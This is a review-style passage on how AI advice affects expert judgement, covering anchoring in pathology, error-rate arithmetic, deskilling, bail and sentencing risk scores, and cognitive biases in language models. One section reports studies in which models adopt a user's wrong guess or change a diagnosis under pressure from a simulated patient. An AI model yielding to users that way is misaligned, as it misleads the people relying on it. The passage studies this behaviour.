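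The high ratings of a useless drug are harder to defend, though they may have been partly due to the question. The researchers wanted the difference between recovery rates with and without the drug. A physician who took "effectiveness" to mean the recovery rate among treated patients would have answered about 70, since 70% of them recovered in both experiments. But treated patients recovered equally often in both groups, so this reading doesn't explain why physicians rated the drug as more effective in one of them.

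### Advice as an anchor

Advice can cause a mistake even when an expert moves only part of the way towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with a real AI. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

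In their final estimates, the pathologists gave a weight of 0.44 to the AI's estimate and 0.55 to their own earlier one. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced pathologists moved their estimates less towards the AI's.

Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but two equally accurate estimators with unrelated errors should give each other's estimates a weight of about half. Anchoring would have been a mistake if the pathologists had moved as far towards bad predictions as towards good ones. They moved less when the AI's advice was worse, although they did not disregard it completely.

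The AI's influence also changed some decisions. A common kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of 560 aided judgements, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side, which gives the study's automation bias rate of 7%. The proportion of initially correct judgements that experts overturned must be higher, because the 560 include cases where the expert had been wrong alone. In another 29 cases, the AI led an expert from the wrong side to the right one.

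By that count the AI did slightly more harm than good, yet the experts' estimates became more accurate. Their average distance from the true figure fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. An estimate can move closer to the true figure but end up on the wrong side of the threshold. If the true figure is 27%, an expert who revises an estimate from 45% to 24% reduces the error from 18 points to 3 but now gives the wrong answer about the test.

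Time pressure did not make overturned judgements more common; there were 19 in each condition. Those made under the countdown were further from the truth (27.8 points away on average, compared with 19.4), but 19 cases are too few for a reliable comparison. Some experts might also have overturned their judgements on a second look without any AI. How many is unknown, because no experts in the study repeated their readings unaided.

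### How the aid's error rate affects the result

In these experiments the AI was wrong far more often than most hospitals would accept. It gave wrong suggestions for 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch's main set and half the cases for one group in Pakistan. Such high rates are useful for studying how people respond to errors, but they can't show whether an aid does more harm than good in practice. That depends on how often it is wrong and how much its correct advice helps:

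accuracy with the aid = (1 − e) × R + e × W

Here e is the aid's error rate, R is the expert's accuracy when the advice is right, and W is the expert's accuracy when the advice is wrong. Suppose an expert is right in 75% of cases when working alone, 90% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice.

| Aid's error rate | Expert's accuracy with the aid | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.8% | +12.8 points |
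| 10% | 85.5% | +10.5 points |
| 30% | 76.5% | +1.5 points |
| 50% | 67.5% | −7.5 points |

The expert is equally easy to mislead in every row, but the aid does harm only if it is wrong more than a third of the time. The same calculation applies to the Pakistani results. If the doctors were right in 90.5% of cases with good advice and 62% with bad advice, an AI that was wrong in one case in ten would leave them right in about 88%. That is 3 points below their accuracy with error-free advice, whereas in the trial they lost 14 points.

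This calculation could be too optimistic, partly because it assumes that people catch the same share of errors when errors are rare. If the attention account is right, they should catch a smaller share, because a nearly perfect aid gives them little reason to check. Radiologists missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare, and people may miss an AI's rare mistakes in the same way. In the example, though, the rarity of the errors matters more than a lower catch rate. If the aid is wrong in 5% of cases and the expert catches only 20% of its errors, accuracy is still 86.5%.

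High error rates also occur outside laboratories. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company had tested it. According to Sánchez, a later check on 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so it was hard for them to notice how often the model was wrong. The pathology AI was also a real system, and it made substantial errors on about half the images, partly because many came from different collections than the one it was trained on.

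The kind of error matters as well. At an error rate of 10%, the expert in the example gains 135 correct decisions per 1,000 cases from right advice and loses 30 from wrong advice. If most of the gains are avoided false alarms and the losses are missed cancers, the aid does no good overall once each loss is 4.5 times as serious as each gain.

Trials of tools in routine use avoid some of these difficulties because they include the errors the tool actually makes. The Swedish screening trial found no increase in cancers diagnosed between screenings, which would be expected if the AI often caused radiologists to overlook cancers. Some radiologists may still have missed cancers because the AI missed them, but the AI's benefits seem to have made up for any such misses.

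Even a reliable AI can do harm when it influences several people who are supposed to check one another. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulated different ways of adding AI to breast screening. Automation bias improved the results when one person read each mammogram but worsened them when several did. This is probably because a single reader becomes more accurate by leaning towards an accurate AI, while two readers who both lean towards it start making the same mistakes, so the second reading catches fewer errors.

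In-Mind argues that the best systems are now so accurate that experts do more damage by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. Clinicians in the kidney and Kenyan trials left much sound advice unused, which supports this argument, although the same person can make both mistakes.

### Less effort

An aid may also change how hard people work. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. Some received recommendations from an AI whose quality he randomly varied. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They put less time and effort into each application and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically, while recruiters with the worse AI got better at working with it.

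The finding implies that improving an aid can make decisions worse. This can happen only if the drop in human effort reduces accuracy by more than the better AI raises it. An AI much better than the recruiters would probably raise accuracy even if they stopped trying. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study also had less at stake than a recruiter who will be blamed for a bad hire, so they may have been quicker to rely on the AI.

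Experiments in medicine do not show a general fall in effort. Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment took about 4% longer with AI, and AuntMinnie reports that the NHS readers' median time rose from 25 seconds on mammograms with no AI marks to 34 seconds on those with four or more. Kidney doctors who expected GPT-5's help gave weaker first answers, but this is at most a hint of reduced effort. Time is an imperfect measure of effort, because a doctor can spend longer looking at the AI's marks while searching the rest of the image less carefully.

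An aid may also be meant to save effort. If an AI handles routine cases as well as an expert would, the expert can spend more time on difficult ones. This reliance becomes a problem when an organisation counts on the expert to check the AI's work and the expert has stopped doing so.

### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on an AI for long enough may get worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. Sánchez reports that the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before or after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other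 recorded differences.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the centres. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's mark and searched less actively without it. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, but the researchers didn't follow the doctors long enough to find out.

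Any loss also has to be weighed against the gain from using the AI, which was about 14 percentage points in the randomised colonoscopy trial. If that gain and the 6-point loss both held at the same hospital, doctors would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they used the AI in at least 30% of procedures. Patients examined without AI would still be worse off.

Losing a skill matters even when machines are better at it, because doctors need the skill when the system is unavailable and to recognise when it is wrong. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists diagnosis, the choice of tests and the management of several chronic diseases among the tasks at which language models reportedly outperform physicians.

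This may be a bigger problem for people who learn their profession with AI from the start. In both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments, the most experienced readers were the hardest to mislead, and they had probably gained most of their experience by reading scans unaided. Commenting on the NHS study in an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, the radiologist Paola Clauser calls for particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists, and for research on how automation bias affects learning.

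## Does AI advice correct an expert's bias or add its own?

AI advice can make experts more accurate without correcting their biases, because accuracy also improves when judgements become less noisy. Suppose doctors overestimate the risk of patients with chest pain by 10 percentage points on average, and their estimates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If advice halves the standard deviation, the error falls to 10² + 10² = 200, but the doctors still overestimate the risk by 10 points on average.

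To correct a bias, the AI has to use the cue the expert neglects and ignore the irrelevant cue that sways them. The expert also has to adjust their judgment towards the advice in the cases where the bias affects it.

### Measuring a correction

Researchers can test for a correction by changing only the cue that causes the bias, then comparing how much the experts' judgements change with and without the AI. In the dice experiment, lawyers who rolled nine gave sentences about two and a half months longer than lawyers who rolled three. If both groups then saw an AI's recommendation and gave it a weight of w, the gap between their sentences would become

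gap with advice = (1 − w) × lawyers' gap + w × AI's gap

The lawyers' own sentences were 8 and 5 months, rounded to whole months. If the AI recommends 6 months whatever the dice show, and the lawyers give its advice a weight of 0.4, their sentences become 7.2 and 5.4 months, and the gap shrinks from 3 months to 1.8. But if the AI's recommendation also changes with the dice, to 7.5 and 4.5 months, the gap stays at 3 months however much weight the lawyers give the advice.

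The formula assumes that both groups give the advice the same weight. People tend to discount advice that is far from their own opinion, so the lawyers whom the dice swayed most may be the least influenced by the AI. If the lawyers at 8 months give the AI a weight of only 0.2, they end at 7.6 months, and the gap between the groups is 2.2 months.

Few experiments have measured a specific bias with and without AI advice, and even fewer have tested professionals. Some studies include no human expert. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024), several AI agents discussed 16 case reports. A simulation like this can show whether an AI avoids a bias, but not whether a doctor would follow its advice.

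### A test with physicians

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both following the same script. The physicians answered four questions about the patient's care and could change each answer after getting advice from the 2023 version of GPT-4.

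The physicians' average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. The gap between the two patients hardly changed, from 16 points before the advice to 15 after it. On net, the physicians corrected about a third of their wrong answers about the man and nearly half of those about the woman. If they had corrected 40% in both groups, the gap would have fallen to about 10 points.

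Goh and his colleagues concluded that the advice helped without making demographic bias worse. The trial can't show whether AI would correct a bias against Black women, because these physicians did better with the Black woman from the start. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. Goh's team suggests that its participants may have behaved differently because somebody was watching them.

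### Base-rate neglect and an unbalanced AI

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people who may neglect base rates get advice from an AI with a similar fault. The AI's fault came from class imbalance, meaning its training data contained far more examples of one outcome than of the others.

Forty-six lay people in the United Kingdom read the symptoms of invented patients and decided whether each had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. For each patient, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer.

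Everyone judged 60 patients with each of two AIs. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases. The other was trained on data in which about 90% of patients had dengue, so it diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers chose the patients so that each AI was right exactly half the time.

| | Balanced AI | Unbalanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 55% | 12% |
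| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 58% | 75% |
| Change in the odds of choosing dengue over a cold after advice | 21% lower | about 58% higher |
| Change in the odds of choosing influenza over a cold after advice | 18% lower | almost none |

Participants mostly resisted the unbalanced AI, but it still pushed them towards dengue. They accepted its correction in only 12% of the cases where it could have corrected them, yet abandoned a right answer in 25% of the cases where it was wrong. Their first answers, given before they saw the advice, also drifted towards dengue as they worked through the patients, whereas with the balanced AI, first answers drifted away from it.

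Von Felten and colleagues concluded that the biased AI amplified base-rate neglect and the unbiased AI reduced it. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. The unbiased AI was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, so it didn't reflect the real base rates either. It started with equal probabilities for dengue and a cold, before any symptoms were factored in. People did choose colds more often after its advice, but that can't be because it supplied the base rate they had neglected.

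It is also unclear how much participants neglected dengue's rarity to begin with. Before any advice, they chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. The researchers took this as a sign that participants were not neglecting its rarity, but a disease with six local cases in Europe should almost never have been the answer. However, participants may reasonably have assumed that a study about three diseases would include plenty of patients with each.

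### Language models' own biases

An AI can reduce an expert's bias only if its own bias is smaller. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether language models show several human biases. To measure anchoring, Jhang asked models for factual quantities after showing them an anchor, a number that supposedly came from a random generator. The anchor was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. The anchoring index is 0 if the anchor makes no difference and 1 if the model's estimates differ by as large a ratio as the two anchors.

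Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored about 0.95. For a true value of 300, that would mean estimates of roughly 440 after the high number and 204 after the low one. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.04, and the average effect was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But Jhang dropped his formal anchoring test for GPT-6.1 Sol because it gave so many correct answers in preliminary tests. A model that can retrieve a fact doesn't need to estimate it, so this result is weak evidence about prison sentences or damages awards, where there is no fact to retrieve.

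The models also did well on base rates. All six model set-ups produced nearly correct probabilities when given how common a condition was and how accurate its test was. Most gynaecologists had got a similar problem wrong. However, Jhang's problems stated every figure, and a patient's file rarely includes the base rate. In a pilot with four problems written as stories, the older GPT-4o mini was wrong by 11 percentage points on average.

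Jhang also tested whether an irrelevant detail affected the models' judgements in everyday decisions. He labelled one option as the current choice or the default, and stated that the label was random. He found no clear effect, though the tests could have missed a small one.

Models seem more easily swayed by a number that could be informative. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), researchers asked models to find errors in passages and sometimes supplied a count of the errors. GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the supplied count closely. Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 barely responded to it, but still found too few errors.

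The order in which a model finds evidence can also affect its answer. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models a search tool and questions about invented people and events. Each first page of results included one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the document supporting the wrong answer first made Claude Opus 5 adopt that answer 26 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

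### Agreement with the user

In another test, Xiao and Yu added a wrong guess to the question, as a user might, and asked each model to check it. Accuracy fell by 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The guess had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

The two GPT models failed mainly because their searches returned less evidence for the right answer. Luna tended to repeat the suggested name in its searches, and a keyword search for a name returns documents that mention it. When GPT-5.6 Sol opened a document that contradicted the user, it never adopted the user's answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, opened contrary evidence about as often as before, but its accuracy still fell by 15 points. Some of the psychiatrists who mistook Alzheimer's disease for depression may also have seen contrary evidence and still reached the wrong diagnosis.

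Telling a model to search for evidence against its leading answer doesn't always help. The instruction raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points and lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5.

Models can also change a diagnosis under pressure from a patient. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) had models make a diagnosis, then put them through three rounds of pressure from a simulated patient with a mistaken belief. The models switched to the patient's belief 23% of the time overall, and 32% of the time when that belief was close to the correct diagnosis. Pressure could also change a model's diagnosis without making it agree with the patient. When the patient insisted on an invented disease, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it in only 3% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 24%.

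An expert who states an opinion in a question may therefore get the same opinion back, which can look like confirmation. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 70% chance that a patient has pneumonia. Suppose also that a model given the case without her opinion diagnoses pneumonia in 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. An answer of "pneumonia" is then four times as likely if the patient has pneumonia, so it should raise her estimate to about 90%.

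Suppose the doctor tells the model she suspects pneumonia and asks whether it agrees. If it agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong, its agreement is very weak evidence and should raise her estimate only to about 72%. If she treats it as an independent second opinion, she will be far too confident. This mistake is called signal dependence neglect. The radiologists seemed to make it too, but here the doctor's own question created the dependence.

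A question can mislead an AI without stating an opinion. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, point out that an account of symptoms that favours one explanation gives a model less context for its diagnosis. The same applies to a doctor's summary. A doctor who has settled on heart failure may mention the patient's breathlessness and swollen ankles but leave out a recent long flight, which would suggest a blood clot. The AI can't correct this omission if nobody tells it about the flight.

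### Where the AI's errors fall

Even an AI that is usually right may fail in the cases where experts most need help. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* called a model's output "biased" if its list of ten possible diagnoses left out the correct one. When this happened, the odds that a doctor would fail to improve were about 46 times as high as when the list included it. The estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 6 to almost 5,900. Showing the doctors the model's reasoning didn't solve the problem.

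The study is better evidence of a lost benefit than of harm, because the researchers grouped doctors who stayed the same with doctors who got worse. The doctors rated the faulty lists less useful, but only after they saw the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they noticed the faults in time.

"Biased" here just means wrong, but some of the errors followed a pattern. Before the experiment with doctors, the researchers tested seven models on 158 patient records. All seven did poorly on the same four diseases, which generally had fewer publications and fewer words in the patients' notes that pointed to them. The models also tended to fail on the patients whom the admitting doctors had diagnosed least well, although they sometimes found a disease the doctors had missed. An AI with this pattern can raise average accuracy while helping least with the diseases that doctors most often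 overlook.

An AI may also favour one course of action over another. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long randomised trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. Some patients could consult a chatbot before their appointment. Its advice tended to favour diagnostic tests over medication, and decisions at the appointments shifted towards tests and away from medication. Whether the chatbot corrected a bias or added one depends on whether these patients would otherwise have received too many drugs and too few tests. Differences between doctors partly average out across a hospital, but a chatbot that everyone uses pushes all decisions the same way.

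### Learning from judgements or from outcomes

A model trained on experts' past judgements can learn their biases and may exaggerate them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people whether each group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose "sad" for 65% of new groups. The same kind of network trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate and had almost no bias.

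The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. Suppose people answered at random but chose "sad" 53% of the time. A model that always chose "sad" would match 53% of their answers, while one that chose "sad" at random 53% of the time would match only 50.2%. A model trained to match as many answers as possible should therefore always choose "sad", and the network did so when Glickman and Sharot trained it on such data. A model that instead output a 53% probability of "sad" would repeat the bias without enlarging it.

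Training on outcomes can avoid this problem. The New York bail algorithm learned from missed court dates, not from judges' decisions, so researchers could use it to show that judges gave the current charge too much weight. But recorded outcomes may also depend on an expert's judgement. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have a blocked artery, and so do 50 of 1,000 patients without it. If doctors test 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, they will find about 40 blockages in the first and 20 in the second. A model trained on those diagnoses would estimate that chest pain doubles the risk, even though the risk is the same in both groups. Later heart attacks and deaths would be better outcomes to train on, because hospitals can record them for untested patients too.

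### When the bias outlasts the advice

People can learn an AI's bias and apply it in their own judgements. Glickman and Sharot had new participants judge the faces, see the biased network's answer and then decide whether to change their own. Before they saw any of the network's answers, these participants chose "sad" about 50% of the time. By the last round, they chose "sad" in 61% of their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's. Participants who saw other people's answers showed no such change.

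People can also learn from good advice. In another task, participants estimated what share of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one had, but the two had influenced them about equally.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested how people make judgments after they stop receiving AI advice. Students and online volunteers judged whether pictures of invented tissue samples contained more dark or light cells, which supposedly showed whether a patient had a disease. A simulated AI gave the right answer for most samples but was always wrong about one kind, with 40% dark cells and 60% light. People working without the AI found these samples easy.

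In the second experiment, people with the AI misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% of people without it. After the researchers switched the AI off, the AI group still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% in the other group. The AI group also tended to repeat the AI's mistake on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only slightly, from 37% to 33%, after the AI's advice stopped. People who practised alone first did no better, getting 37% wrong once the AI began advising them. About 81% of participants in that experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

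Warning people that an AI makes mistakes helps somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students using an AI misclassified 13% of the difficult samples if they had been told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, and 29% if they hadn't. After the AI was gone, the rates were 7% and 19%, though that difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias did reduce the bias people acquired. But in a third, even people who had been warned made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it.

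The participants in these tissue-sample experiments had learned their task only minutes earlier and, after a short practice round, got no feedback on their answers. An experienced pathologist with years of feedback may be harder to mislead. A trainee who learns to read slides with an AI is more like the participants, especially if nobody checks the trainee's answers against a later test or outcome.

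## When experts overrule an algorithm, are they right?

Paul Meehl, who made the comparison between experts and formulas famous, also described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. The formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, but this one means he won't go. Psychologists now use "broken leg" for any rare but decisive fact that a formula leaves out.

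### Why people see too many broken legs

It takes very strong evidence to overturn a confident prediction. If the professor has a 90% chance of going out, the odds are 9 to 1. For a new fact to make him more likely to stay home than go out, it must be more than nine times as common on evenings when he stays home as on evenings when he goes out. A broken leg easily passes this test. A headache or a pile of unmarked essays probably doesn't, but noticing one can feel like the same kind of discovery.

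Almost every case also contains something unusual. If a file includes 20 unrelated and irrelevant details, and each has a 5% chance of striking the reader as exceptional, 64% of files will seem to contain at least one exception. Experience may not teach experts to stop overruling the algorithm because of such details, since a judge who detains someone the algorithm rated as safe never learns whether that person would have come back to court.

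Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who can overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong corrections than right ones. We should expect the same of anyone who can't tell real exceptions from apparent ones.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Most of the evidence on professionals overruling algorithms comes from American courts, where judges often reject a risk score's recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor score that some judges see at bail hearings. Court staff calculated the score in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

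The score came with a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which means that the defendant signs a promise to return and pays nothing. The judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area. The judge therefore had some chance of learning about a broken leg, meaning a decisive fact that the score didn't take into account.

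In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The table shows how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation.

| Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |

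Seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by less than six percentage points. Judges required cash bail in about 25% of cases whether or not they saw it, so the score seems to have had more effect on which defendants had to pay than on how many did.

To find out whether those changes were improvements, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of decision as errors: cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it, and a signature bond for someone who then missed court or committed a crime. Nobody can observe the first kind directly, but random assignment makes it possible to compare how often it happened in the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the judge gives 750 of them a signature bond. Without the score, 150 of the 750 misbehave and 600 behave. With it, 130 misbehave and 620 behave. Since the groups are alike, they should contain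 the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. With the score, 20 more of these people get one, so 20 fewer are needlessly given cash bail. The score would have prevented 40 errors, 20 of each kind, though the total number of errors in each group remains unknown.

In the real data, the score did not significantly change the judge's errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. It also did not make the judge clearly better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but little overall effect.

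The score alone would have been harsher than the judge. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and would have imposed it unnecessarily on more people than the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, which was harsher than the judge too. They tried only one model with one prompt, so this is weak evidence about language models in general.

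The judge was therefore right to reject many of the recommendations, but this doesn't show that the judge predicted behaviour better than the score. Only about 6% of the defendants committed a new violent crime. If preventing violence is the only aim, a rule that requires cash bail from 36% of defendants will require it needlessly from about 30%, even if it ranks them perfectly by risk, while a judge who requires it from 25% can do so needlessly from at most 25%. The county could have made the recommendations more lenient without changing the score, by raising the risk level at which they switched to cash bail.

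Whether the judge's leniency was better than following the score alone also depends on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the judge did better even if needless cash bail is only 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime. Below those ratios, it is unclear from the data whether the judge or the score did better.

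### Leniency for the young in Virginia

Judges sometimes overrule a risk score for reasons unrelated to prediction. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to help courts keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but systematically departed from the recommendations.

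In the 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for a lenient recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Because the two groups were so similar, the difference shows that the recommendation influenced judges. Even so, judges kept fewer than half of the offenders recommended for leniency out of jail and prison.

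An appendix to the published study shows who gained and lost from the judges' discretion. Stevenson and Doleac compared people with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, and accounted for differences between judges. The percentages below are converted from their estimates.

| Characteristic | Difference in sentence |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
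| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

The tool's risk score already counts a defendant's youth, because young people are more likely to reoffend, so judges who overrule it because a defendant is young aren't using information it lacks. But courts have traditionally treated young offenders as less to blame, and judges may consider blame in sentencing. If judges had followed every recommendation, the tool would have raised young people's chance of being locked up by 15 percentage points relative to older people's. With judges free to overrule it, the rise was 4 points. Reoffending rates can't show whether the judges were right to spare these defendants, because the judges were weighing something besides reoffending.

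The longer sentences for Black defendants are much harder to defend. They remained when Stevenson and Doleac also controlled for a second risk score that used race as a predictor, so the first score's omission of race doesn't explain them. Introducing the tool had no clear effect on the statewide racial gap, though the gap widened in the courts that seemed to respond to the tool most.

The tool did not detectably reduce reoffending or the number of people locked up. Its predictions were weak, with an AUC of 0.58, not much better than chance. A more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built from more data reached only 0.59. In their simulations, strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young defendants. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac read as a sign that judges did not find them useful.

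### The judges who beat the algorithm

Bail decisions are easier to evaluate than sentencing decisions because bail judges have a narrower task. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law there required judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The judges overruled 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

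Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of them get into trouble. If releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have lowered that figure to 15%, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order would match it exactly. This comparison avoids the problem in Wisconsin, where a strict cut-off could make a good ranking look bad.

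Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could deal with the selective labels problem by looking at judges who released nearly everyone with scores similar to the detained defendants'. They used the behavior of those released defendants to estimate how the detained ones would have behaved.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version of the study accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random, but the plausible range runs from about 40% to 97%.

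Luck alone doesn't explain the difference, because judges who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second. Results for individual judges were noisy, so the researchers compared a group of judges who were probably better with a group who were probably worse. The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and had similar experience. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

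The two groups also used the algorithm's own inputs in nearly the same way. The difference between them came from information the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs, much as Goldberg had built formulas that imitated clinical psychologists. Like Goldberg's psychologists, the worse judges did worse than the model of their own decisions. The better judges outperformed their model, so the decisions that differed from its predictions must have reflected useful information.

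Both the better and the worse judges made most of their decisions before the hearing, based on a written report that included facts the algorithm did not use. The worse judges were less likely to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact was a particularly good predictor. They were more likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose reports mentioned an aggravating factor such as a threat to others, even though those facts did predict trouble.

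In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race. They also imposed cash bail less often, and were more likely to order supervision before trial or treatment for drug or alcohol problems. Some of their success may therefore have come from lowering defendants' risk, for example by sending addicted defendants to treatment that worked, rather than from predicting it better.

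The worse judges also seemed to react more strongly to other defendants' crimes. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Across all the judges, the extra detentions were mainly of people the algorithm rated low-risk, and they did not detectably reduce the rate of trouble among those released. Doctors who prescribed less warfarin after one patient bled may have made the same kind of mistake.

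Angelova and colleagues cite studies of other professions that also suggest overrides often do harm. Hiring managers who frequently overruled a test ended up with worse employees. Most of the times doctors departed from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, they had no measurable justification in how patients responded to treatment. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception is warranted.

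### Averaging away a broken leg

An expert who knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out can still give it too little weight. For example, a formula might give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema, while an expert who knows the professor has a broken leg estimates 2%. If the expert averages the two, the estimate becomes 46%.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) asked people to forecast product demand with the help of an algorithm that lacked some of the relevant information. People tended to average the algorithm's forecast with their own, and gave it much the same weight whether or not they had important information that it lacked. The researchers call this naive advice weighting.

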